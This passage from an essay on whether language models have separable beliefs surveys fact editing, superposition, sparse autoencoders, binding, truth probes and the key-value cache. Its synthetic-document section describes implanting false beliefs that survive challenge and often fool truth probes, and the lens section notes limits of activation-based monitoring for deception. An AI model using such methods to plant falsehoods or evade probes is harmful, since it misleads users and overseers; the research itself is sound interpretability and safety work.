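In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME works by rewriting a fact where the model stores it. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the information each part of the model carried, then edited the fact at several layers. If ROME worked by rewriting a stored record, the edits should have been most successful at the layers where tracing found the fact.

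They found no such relationship. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer they tested except the last.

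Meng and colleagues had found that edits carried over to paraphrases best when made in the middle layers, where causal tracing also showed the strongest effects. Both results can be true, because they compared averages over many facts. Some layers are better to edit on average, but the trace of a particular fact doesn't show where to edit that fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a large enough addition favouring "Rome" in one layer can outweigh everything that favours "Paris". A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the researchers made the change, or in any one place.

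This affects how we should describe the result, but it doesn't count against functional discreteness. If the old information is still in the weights, the model has gained a new disposition that masks the old one, whereas a person who replaces one belief with another does not ordinarily keep the first.

### Teaching a false fact with documents

Another way to change a belief is synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on many documents written as if the new fact were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with telling the model the false fact in a prompt.

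Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a made-up recent news event, and others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, another language model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

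They then measured how deeply the model held the belief. In one case, they taught it that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that someone had trained it on something false, and had a second model argue against the belief over four turns of conversation.

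AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of the fact without producing a coherent belief. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, which handles single statements, so the researchers had to break each story into sentences. Models that had the false fact only in their prompt used it in practical tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Document training did much better. The model used most of the implanted facts in indirect reasoning and defended them under pressure, sometimes citing supporting details from the documents.

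The exceptions were mainly facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's account, this model fits only part of the stereotype for believing the law.

Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. These usually classified an implanted falsehood as true. A stricter kind of probe could still tell most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, though not the most plausible ones. The researchers point out that a difference in activations may come from the unusual wording of the training documents rather than from disbelief.

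Later work has found limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted these tests to an implanted belief about reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in a task. Training on reward hacking still caused wider misbehaviour despite the implanted belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents that matched whichever facts were listed in a special section of its prompt. The model then believed those facts more firmly than it did with ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenge it gave them up more readily than models that had stored the facts in their weights after training on documents.

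Document training produces deeper beliefs partly because it teaches a fact together with related claims. Slocum and colleagues based each set of documents on a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. Their measures of depth also don't count how many unrelated facts changed, so the results are better evidence about whether a model can acquire a belief than about whether it can acquire one without changing others.

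### Removing a fact

Most editing experiments replace one fact with another. A model that has forgotten a fact should instead have no answer, as when someone forgets where he put his keys. Hase and colleagues tried a version of this by lowering the probability of the correct answer. Causal tracing was no more useful for choosing where to make this edit than it had been for inserting new facts.

A model may still contain information even when it gives the answer a low probability. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, has often failed to remove it fully. The model may refuse or wrongly answer the questions used in training, then answer correctly when they are reworded. A small amount of new training can also bring back much of the knowledge that seemed lost.

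When Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained McCloskey and Cohen's kind of network on old sums, it also relearned them quickly. Quick relearning alone doesn't show that the facts were still stored, because retraining on a fact also teaches it again. A better test is to remove many facts that can't be inferred from one another, retrain the model on half of them, and ask about the other half. If the model answers those correctly too, the information must still have been in the weights.

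On a dispositional view, a model that has only stopped expressing a fact may have partly lost the belief. If beliefs are stored representations, the model may still have the belief but be unable to retrieve it, like a person with a name on the tip of their tongue. If the belief is still there, an unlearning method that leaves neighbouring facts intact hasn't shown that the model can lose one belief alone. Vigouroux and Sharkey's removal of a single Python abbreviation is more convincing because they removed the weights the model had used to produce it, but the abbreviation was a short memorized phrase.

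### Do people change their beliefs one at a time?

People's beliefs also change in clusters, as Henry's did in Egan's story about the unplugged phone. Someone who became convinced that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also change their mind about which country it was in and where to buy a ticket. So an edit that changed one answer and nothing else would make the model less like a person.

This is a good reply to anyone who counts every further change as evidence against separate beliefs, but it doesn't justify all of those changes. Nobody would infer from the Eiffel Tower's being in Rome that the Louvre was there too, and CounterFact's neighbour score measures changes of roughly this kind. After an edit, a model's answers may change together only because their keys overlap, and not because some are reasons for others, as is usually the case when a person's beliefs change together.

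The reply also makes the missing consequences seem more serious. If beliefs normally change in clusters, an edit that changes the tower's city but not its country has changed too little. People miss consequences too. Someone can hear that a shop has closed and still plan to stop there on the way home. But people usually notice the mistake as soon as they are asked about it, while models edited with AlphaEdit often failed when Slocum and colleagues asked them about a direct consequence.

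It is sometimes unclear which other beliefs should change along with a fact. Slocum and colleagues ask whether, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the Earth's year would have a different length or something else would keep it the same. Two physicists who came to believe in such a law could reasonably disagree, depending on which of their other beliefs they were more willing to give up. For a fact like this, researchers can't judge whether a model's other changes are right until they decide what else is true in the imagined world, so Slocum and colleagues wrote those details into the documents.

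## How many things can one activation pattern represent at once?

One activation pattern can represent several features at once. A network can also represent far more features than it has units, as long as only a few are active at a time. When too many are active, different combinations of features can produce the same pattern.

Participants in the debate about Network A assumed that activations are tidier than this, with a separate point in hidden-unit space for each proposition. More recently, Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, matched active attitudes with activations and inactive ones with weights. But if one activation pattern also carries many overlapping contents, finding a single thought in it could be as hard as finding a single belief in shared weights.

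### Room for extra directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, written as a vector of length 1. The activation pattern is then the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A later unit can read a feature by taking the dot product of the pattern and the feature's direction.

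Features with perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other's readings, just as the orthogonal codes in the four-weight network didn't. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, tens of billions of directions can fit with every pair within 6° of perpendicular, so no two have a dot product above about 0.1.

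These extra directions help only if few features are active at once, because each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. With random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the disturbance is the same size as the crosstalk between stored facts, so 100 active features shift a reading by about 0.1. With 10,000 active features, the shift is about 1, as large as the reading of an active feature.

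Unlike facts stored by the plain Hebb rule, however, features cause no disturbance while they are inactive, however many there are.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a mathematical result about networks that read all their features with one fixed set of weighted sums. For the readings to be accurate for every combination of up to k active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the number of available features. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore takes nearly four times as many dimensions, while squaring the number available takes only about twice as many. Methods that search for the few active features can use fewer dimensions, but it is unclear whether a network's layers could do this search.

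### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has five features but only two hidden units. We can space the features' directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and number them in order. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. The table gives the reading on each direction.

| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
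| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 at strength 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If feature 1 is active alone, a threshold of 0.5 correctly picks it out. The threshold also works when two neighbouring features are active, although their strengths come out too high. It fails when features 1 and 3 are both active. Their directions, (1, 0) and (−0.81, 0.59), add up to (0.19, 0.59), which is the same pattern that feature 2 produces alone at strength 0.62. The threshold therefore picks out feature 2, which is inactive, and misses the two active features.

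The hidden units hold the same two numbers in both cases, so no method of reading the pattern alone could tell them apart. If feature 1 stands for dogs, feature 2 for fur and feature 3 for fish, the network could be representing either a dog with a fish or something moderately furry. An observer could find out which by looking at the input, but any later layer that receives only these two numbers must respond to both cases identically.

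The ambiguity also affects attempts to remove a feature. Subtracting the dog direction from the pattern leaves exactly the pattern for a fish. That is the right result if the pattern came from a dog and a fish, but not if it came from something furry, since the input then contained neither animal.

### Networks that learn to overlap their features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. They used "superposition" in its newer sense, for activations that represent more features than they have dimensions.

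They gave each network a list x of feature values. Each value was 0 with a certain probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a smaller number of hidden values, h, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, b is a list of biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, weighting errors on important features more heavily.

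With five features, two hidden units and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon as in the table.

Shi and colleagues explain why sparsity matters with an example of two features and a single hidden unit. Each feature independently has a value of 1 with probability p and is otherwise absent. If the features have opposite directions, the network reads both correctly unless both are present, when they cancel out and it misses both. The average squared error is 2p². A network that stored only one feature and always gave 0 for the other would have an error of p. If p is 0.1, the error is 0.02 with both features stored and 0.1 with only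 one. If each feature is present more than half the time, storing only one is better.

The ReLU matters too, since Elhage and colleagues found no superposition in networks without it. In the pentagon, it removes the readings of −0.81. A negative bias can remove those of 0.31, but it makes the readings of weaker features inaccurate. If the network makes each direction about a fifth longer and sets each bias to −0.45, a single feature at full strength has a reading of 1 and the others have readings of 0, but a single feature at half strength has a reading of only 0.28 instead of 0.5.

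In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the directions of many features also formed regular shapes, namely opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues measured a feature's share of a dimension by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the directions, including its own. Each feature in a pentagon gets 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about two-fifths of a dimension, so five features fill two dimensions.

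The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while those that never did tended to get opposite ones. If a network's inputs often contain dogs with fish, training may therefore keep it from confusing that combination with a furry thing.

Elhage and colleagues doubted that the shapes would carry over to real networks, suggesting they might be "too elegant to be true". Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, later proved limits on the reconstruction error that agree with some of the original findings. But *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that unfinished training can look like superposition. In a network with 20 features and 20 hidden units, every feature could have had its own dimension, yet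 at 99% sparsity about 82% at first appeared superposed.

It is harder to show that a language model has superposed features. Many of its units respond to several unrelated things, but they could do so even if the features didn't overlap. For example, if two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), conclusive evidence of superposition requires identifying more features than there are units.

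### Looking for features with a sparse autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their toy networks, but nobody has a list of the features of a language model. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on activation patterns recorded from the model. From a recorded pattern h, it calculates a much longer list z of strengths, then uses them to reconstruct the pattern:

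z = ReLU(Uh + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and together the columns form a "dictionary". U is a matrix of weights, and a and c are biases. In the original version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second part penalizes the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some later versions instead fix how many entries can be active.

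In the pentagon puzzle, this penalty favours feature 2 even if the input contained features 1 and 3. A dictionary with the correct five directions can reconstruct (0.19, 0.59) perfectly from features 1 and 3 at full strength, with a penalty of 2λ, or from feature 2 alone, with a penalty of 0.62λ. Feature 2 may be the better guess if few features are usually active, but the researchers built that assumption into the method.

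Shi and colleagues report that researchers have trained a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. Many entries have a clear meaning. One in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when Anthropic held it at a high value, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the entry's direction affects what the model does. However, the number of entries in a dictionary doesn't measure how many features a model has. Gemma Scope, a collection of over 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, was released with a warning that many of its entries probably overlap.

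### Splitting, absorption and what is left over

A single entry in a small dictionary may become several more specific entries in a larger one. This is called feature splitting, and it makes features hard to count. In one comparison Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 entries for a cluster around one direction in which the activations varied a lot, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token hardly changed the output, so the 593 entries mostly described variation that made little difference to the model.

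A specific entry can also replace a general one on some inputs, which researchers call absorption. A dictionary might have one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Using both for "lion" incurs two penalties, but the general entry can stay off if the "lion" direction includes some of the L direction. A researcher might then conclude that the model does not represent "lion" as starting with L.

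A design called a Matryoshka autoencoder can greatly reduce absorption. In Gemma 2 2B, it lowered a measure of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, though it accounted for slightly less of the variation in the activations. The first part of its dictionary must reconstruct the pattern without the rest, so general entries can't depend on more specific ones. In a benchmark of seven designs, enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries worsened absorption in all except Matryoshka.

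Dictionaries also leave part of the activations unexplained. The three that Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet each accounted for at least 65% of the variation, so up to 35% was left over. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues estimated the unexplained share for a dictionary with N entries as

0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,000 entries and 22% for a million. If the trend continued, no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%. Part of what is left over may not be sparse or consist of single directions. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and swapping one point for another changed the models' answers in simple tasks. A dictionary of single directions can only approximate a circle, using several entries.

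A dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common dictionary designs accounted for about 67% of the variation but came close to only three of the 3,200 directions, while another design found 99.9% of them. Researchers can't run this check on real activations because they don't know the true directions.

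Entries that make sense to people aren't a reliable sign either. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a real model while preventing part of them from learning, for example by leaving the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict when entries are active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. But in a stricter test by other researchers, which involved redirecting a model's answers by changing a few entries, dictionaries with random directions did much worse than trained ones.

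### Different dictionaries for the same model

If a model had one correct list of features and sparse autoencoders could find it, training one twice should give roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. They paired features from two of the resulting lists and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

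For a layer of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 entries each shared only 30% of their entries. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings, such as the abbreviated names of countries in American court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses.

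A larger study makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser. Most entries had matches in nearly all the dictionaries, while a smaller group had matches in almost none.

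Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some of the stable entries, the ones that kept reappearing, and separately switched off four times as many of the unstable ones, which are active less often. Switching off the stable entries did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable entries more often responded to superficial things such as word fragments and punctuation.

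Taken together, though, the unstable entries covered much the same part of the activation space in each dictionary, so they weren't random, even though their individual directions differed. In the same way, two surveyors can map one field using axes at different angles. The network may have no single correct way of dividing such a region into features, even though the region itself is real.

### Are the features in the network or in the description?

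Researchers tested dictionaries on models trained on records of chess games, where they knew in advance what the models should represent. Simple classifiers trained to read facts about the board from the activations scored 0.98 out of 1. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 when a single entry had to identify each fact, and 0.85 when several entries could be combined to rebuild the board. For an untrained model, the corresponding scores were 0.11 and 0.01. The trained model's activations therefore contained the information about the board, but the dictionaries did not always divide it up as a chess player would.

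We can tell whether a division belongs to the network by looking at how later layers use it. If changing one direction reliably changes the matching part of the model's behaviour and little else, the feature is functionally discrete, even though it shares its units with many others. Entries that reappear in many dictionaries are good candidates, but reappearing isn't enough, because all the dictionaries are trained to use few active entries. If only one dictionary separates two features and both have the same effect on the model, the separation is better seen as part of the analyst's description.

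On this test, activations are partly discrete, but they aren't the neat points that Network A suggested. Neither activations nor weights have a separate physical part for each content. The main difference is that an activation pattern only has to distinguish the few features active at one time, while the weights have to preserve everything the network has learned.

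## Can a particular thought be picked out of an activation pattern?

Researchers can find single concepts in a language model's activations, and replacing one concept with another often changes the model's answer as expected. Finding a whole thought is harder, because different thoughts can involve the same concepts. For example, the thought that a dog is chasing a cat and the thought that a cat is chasing a dog both involve the concepts of a dog, a cat and chasing.

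If an activation pattern is just the sum of its features' directions, the thoughts "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" have the same pattern. Let d, h and c be the directions for "dog", "chase" and "cat". The first thought has the pattern d + h + c and the second has c + h + d, which is the same list of numbers. The binding problem is the problem of working out how a system records which things go together.

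### Keeping track of what goes with what

A network can represent roles more flexibly with temporary tags than with a separate direction for each role, such as one for a dog that chases and another for a dog that runs away. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) reports such tags in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families. When a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, the model attaches one vector to its activations for "green" and "square" and a different vector to those for "blue" and "circle". It can then identify the circle's colour by finding the colour with the same tag.

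If the model adds the tags to the words' activation patterns, they help only because each word has its own pattern. A single pattern that summed all four words and their tags would be the same for a green square and a blue circle as for a green circle and a blue square, because each tag would appear twice in both sums. So the thought that the square is green may be spread over the patterns at several tokens.

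The tags may partly record order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that part of the activation space mainly encodes the order in which a text mentions things, and that this part has a causal role in binding. But order is unreliable in long lists, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms*. In their example, one text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. Another states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation pattern at the last token of the second text into the model's run on the first. The new answer depends on what the pattern carries:

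| What the pattern carries | New answer |
|---|---|
| The position "second in the list" | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

When the list had 20 items, position determined a small Gemma 2 model's answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. The name and the pointer helped account for the rest. A simple model that combined all three predicted the probabilities of different answers with 95% agreement.

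One token's pattern can also carry facts about two people. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained classifiers to read the characters' traits from its activations. At the end of a sentence about one character, the classifiers could read that character's trait almost perfectly and often the previous character's too, from largely separate directions. The model used the information about the previous character to answer questions such as who came after Alice, but not to answer whether anyone in the story was tall, even though that answer could be read from its activations.

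This may explain why many large models could not reliably work out what Bob prepares from the statements "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food" and "Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks". The sentence structure tends to make a model store two relations at one token. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could do it.

### What a thought log would record

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a goal for research. A thought log would be a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then the judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

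A complete log of standing beliefs could be endless for the same reason that tacit beliefs are. Chalmers suggests that a log could be limited to active attitudes, such as judgements, his preferred term for occurrent beliefs.

Even a perfect list of active concepts would not identify a particular thought. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A list of propositions would not be enough either, because it would not distinguish between believing a proposition, wanting it to be true, and only supposing it for the sake of argument.

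Chalmers finds shortcomings in four current methods. Causal tracing and probes test for propositions that researchers choose in advance, so they would miss a thought nobody anticipated. Sparse autoencoders can produce an open-ended list, but mostly of concepts rather than propositions. A model's written reasoning consists of sentences, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

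In 2024 Feng, Russell and Steinhardt combined probes to get closer to whole propositions. They used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to check which names and countries the model had bound together. They could then read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This works only for the kinds of propositions they built probes for.

### Probes for truth

Slocum and colleagues used truth probes on implanted facts. Researchers train these probes to tell true statements from false ones. Such a probe typically compares a weighted sum of a model's activations with a threshold. A probe that works for statements on any subject might be detecting the model's attitude to a statement and not just the topic.

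However, a probe may learn something that only correlates with truth. Suppose someone trains a probe on statements like the first two in this table.

| Statement | True? | Familiar pair of ideas? |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroos are marsupials | Yes | Yes |
| Dogs are marsupials | No | No |
| Kangaroos are not marsupials | No | Yes |
| Dogs are not marsupials | Yes | No |

The probe could get both of these right by detecting whether the two ideas often occur together, but it would then get the last two statements wrong. A fair test of a truth probe therefore needs new statements for which truth and its likely substitutes lead to different answers.

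Slocum and colleagues' work provides a test of this sort. They implanted falsehoods in a model by training it on documents, and their probes usually classified those falsehoods as true, so the probes were not detecting truth itself. The readings probably depended on what the model's weights stored, because the training had changed those weights. But the training had also made the false statements familiar, so this result alone doesn't show whether the probes detected belief or familiarity.

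Even a probe that reliably tracked what a model accepts would not directly reveal a standing belief. To get a reading about kangaroos, a researcher normally gives the model a sentence about kangaroos. A positive reading might then show an occurrent belief, like the one a person has when asked whether kangaroos are marsupials. If the probe gave the same reading across many wordings and contexts, that would be indirect evidence of a standing belief, because the weights stay the same while the wordings and contexts change. These readings still would not show that the model ever has the thought without being prompted.

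Other probes read information that cannot be a standing belief. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained probes to detect the piece on each square. The position changes with every move, so the weights can't already contain it. When the researchers altered the activations so that a square read as white instead of black, the network chose moves that better suited the altered board. This is much better evidence than the probe reading alone, because Bogdan and Lindsey's results show that a classifier can read information that a model doesn't use for the task.

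### What an intervention has to show

Changing an activation pattern can change a model's answer even if the pattern represents nothing relevant, as a large random change might. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out a stricter standard in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

The first step is to describe what the network is supposed to be doing with a simple causal model. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the simple model could have three steps, in which the clue determines the animal and the animal determines the number of legs. The next step is to specify which network states correspond to which states of the simple model, and likewise for interventions. The two must then satisfy

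τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the simple model, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the simple model, and τ translates the network's states into the simple model's. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding intervention on the simple model.

This has to hold for a whole set of interventions. If a pattern represents the animal, replacing the pattern for a spider with the one for an ant should change the answer from 8 to 6, and replacing it with the one for a bird should change it to 2. Geiger and colleagues note that a state's content often depends on its causes as well as its effects, so clues about spiders in the prompt should also cause the spider pattern.

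How strict this standard is depends on which translations we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four on-off inputs, in which one part checks whether the first two match and another checks whether the last two match. In a second circuit, no single part checks the last two, but an observer can work out whether they match by comparing two other parts. With a suitable translation, the two circuits count as equivalent. If we allow complicated translations too freely, we may find representations of things that no part of the network represents in any useful sense.

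### Replacing a spider with an ant

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) performed the spider experiment on Claude models and reported it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory that people can report and reason with information when their brains broadcast it to many processes at once.

The researchers first looked for directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to produce particular tokens, either immediately or later. They measured how small changes at one layer affect the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for the tokens are

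scores = WJh

where h is the current activation pattern and W is the matrix that normally turns the final layer into token scores. The tokens with the highest scores are a rough list of the concepts that the model is disposed to express. Averaging over many prompts separates this general disposition from the pattern's effect in one context. They call the method the Jacobian lens.

For the prompt about webs, "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the spider and ant directions in the pattern and changed nothing else, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

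Another experiment applied the same swap to different questions. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. These swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, so the model's representation may not have matched the direction for a single token.

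Because the lens identifies directions by their effects, Gurnee and colleagues also identified concepts by their causes, averaging the activation patterns from prompts that implied the same concept through different clues. They then split the result into a part made from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part explained only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it produced the predicted answer for 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so for 28%, and for only 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original values. These results don't exactly match the simple causal model, but they are strong evidence that particular contents in an activation pattern can cause answers because of what they represent.

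A similar experiment could show which belief Clouseau used. Suppose a language model concludes that the butler is lying, and a pattern for the cancelled train occurs before it reaches that conclusion. Removing the pattern might make no difference if the model then used the fact that the hotel was closed instead. Researchers could prevent this by also holding the activation along the hotel direction at its original value. If the model no longer reached the conclusion, it had depended on the thought about the train.

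Some results already resemble a belief that is present but not in use. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, even though "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks.

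Information can also guide a model without appearing in the lens. When a model continued a text, it broke its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers then appeared. Clouseau's belief about the hotel similarly influenced him without coming to mind, but the model was representing the width in its current activations, not just in its weights.

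The lens also supports the idea that only a few thoughts are occurrent at once. Only about 25 of its directions were meaningfully active at a time. When a model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present in the lens at any point.

### Concepts without roles

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and researchers can't make sense of some of its readings. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that it presents concepts as an unstructured list. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the list doesn't show how they are related.

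Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the part of the activations that the lens picks out also records who did what to whom. They gave two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen3.6 model sentences about pairs of people, such as a doctor treating someone, and varied the word order and grammar. Classifiers could identify each person's role almost perfectly from the full activation pattern. The classifiers did worse with the lens part alone than with a random part of the same size.

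Removing the ten most active lens directions specifically harmed the ability to track roles in only one of the three models, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. So the lens part may matter for binding in some models, but a person reading it would usually not learn the roles. Dawlah and colleagues point out that this is a problem for using the lens to monitor a model, because "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" involve the same concepts.

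Their success in reading roles from the full pattern doesn't show that the models use the information in that form. Truth probes have the same limitation. Feng and Steinhardt's interventions are better evidence of use, though they were done on older models. Other methods turn an activation pattern into a free-text description, which can express relations between concepts. Gurnee and colleagues warn, however, that such descriptions may include claims with no basis in the activations.

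## Is a transformer's cached context more like a thought or a standing belief?

A transformer's cached context is more like a short-lived standing belief than a thought, even though it consists of activations. It lasts while the model processes other things, it can go unused, and it carries information from thousands of tokens at once. It is less clear whether the cache divides into separate beliefs, because what the model stores for later tokens often includes conclusions it drew from earlier ones.

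### What the model keeps from each token

In each attention layer, the model multiplies a token's list of numbers by weight matrices to get a key k and a value v. It keeps both so that later tokens can draw on them, and this store is the key-value cache. When the model processes a later token, it calculates a query q and reads from the cache the sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / (exp(q·k₁/√d) + exp(q·k₂/√d) + …)

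Here d is the number of values in a key. The softmax calculation gives the shares aᵢ, which add up to 1. A key that matches the query better gets a larger share.

Suppose a prompt states that the morning train isn't running and that the village hotel is closed, and each statement is cached as one key and one value. If q·k/√d is 5 for the train and 0 for the hotel, the train's value gets 99.3% of the attention weight and the hotel's gets 0.7%. A later query about the hotel could reverse these weights without changing either cached entry.

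A real statement leaves many entries in the cache, because the model stores keys and values for every token in every layer, usually several of each. For example, a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value stores 65,536 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that is 128 KiB per token, or about 1.3 GB for 10,000 tokens.

### Many patterns at once

Ramsey and colleagues objected that activation patterns vanish with their input and that a network has only one at a time. Neither is true of the cache. The entries about the train and the hotel all stay in place while the model reads a page about plaid ties. They can outlast the conversation, because companies that run language models often save a cache and reuse it for later requests that begin with the same text.

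Even if we count the whole cache and the current activations as a single pattern, parts of that pattern stay the same while others change, so having only one pattern would no longer limit the network to one belief.

A transformer's cached vectors can change what it writes next even when the text so far is the same, so the text isn't its only memory. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) compared two runs of a model that had the same text up to the first digit of an answer but different cache entries at one position, because of a small earlier edit to a feed-forward layer. Exchanging all the affected entries reproduced the other run's continuation exactly. Exchanging only the values moved the model's preference about 54% of the way toward the other run's, and exchanging only the keys moved it about 14%.

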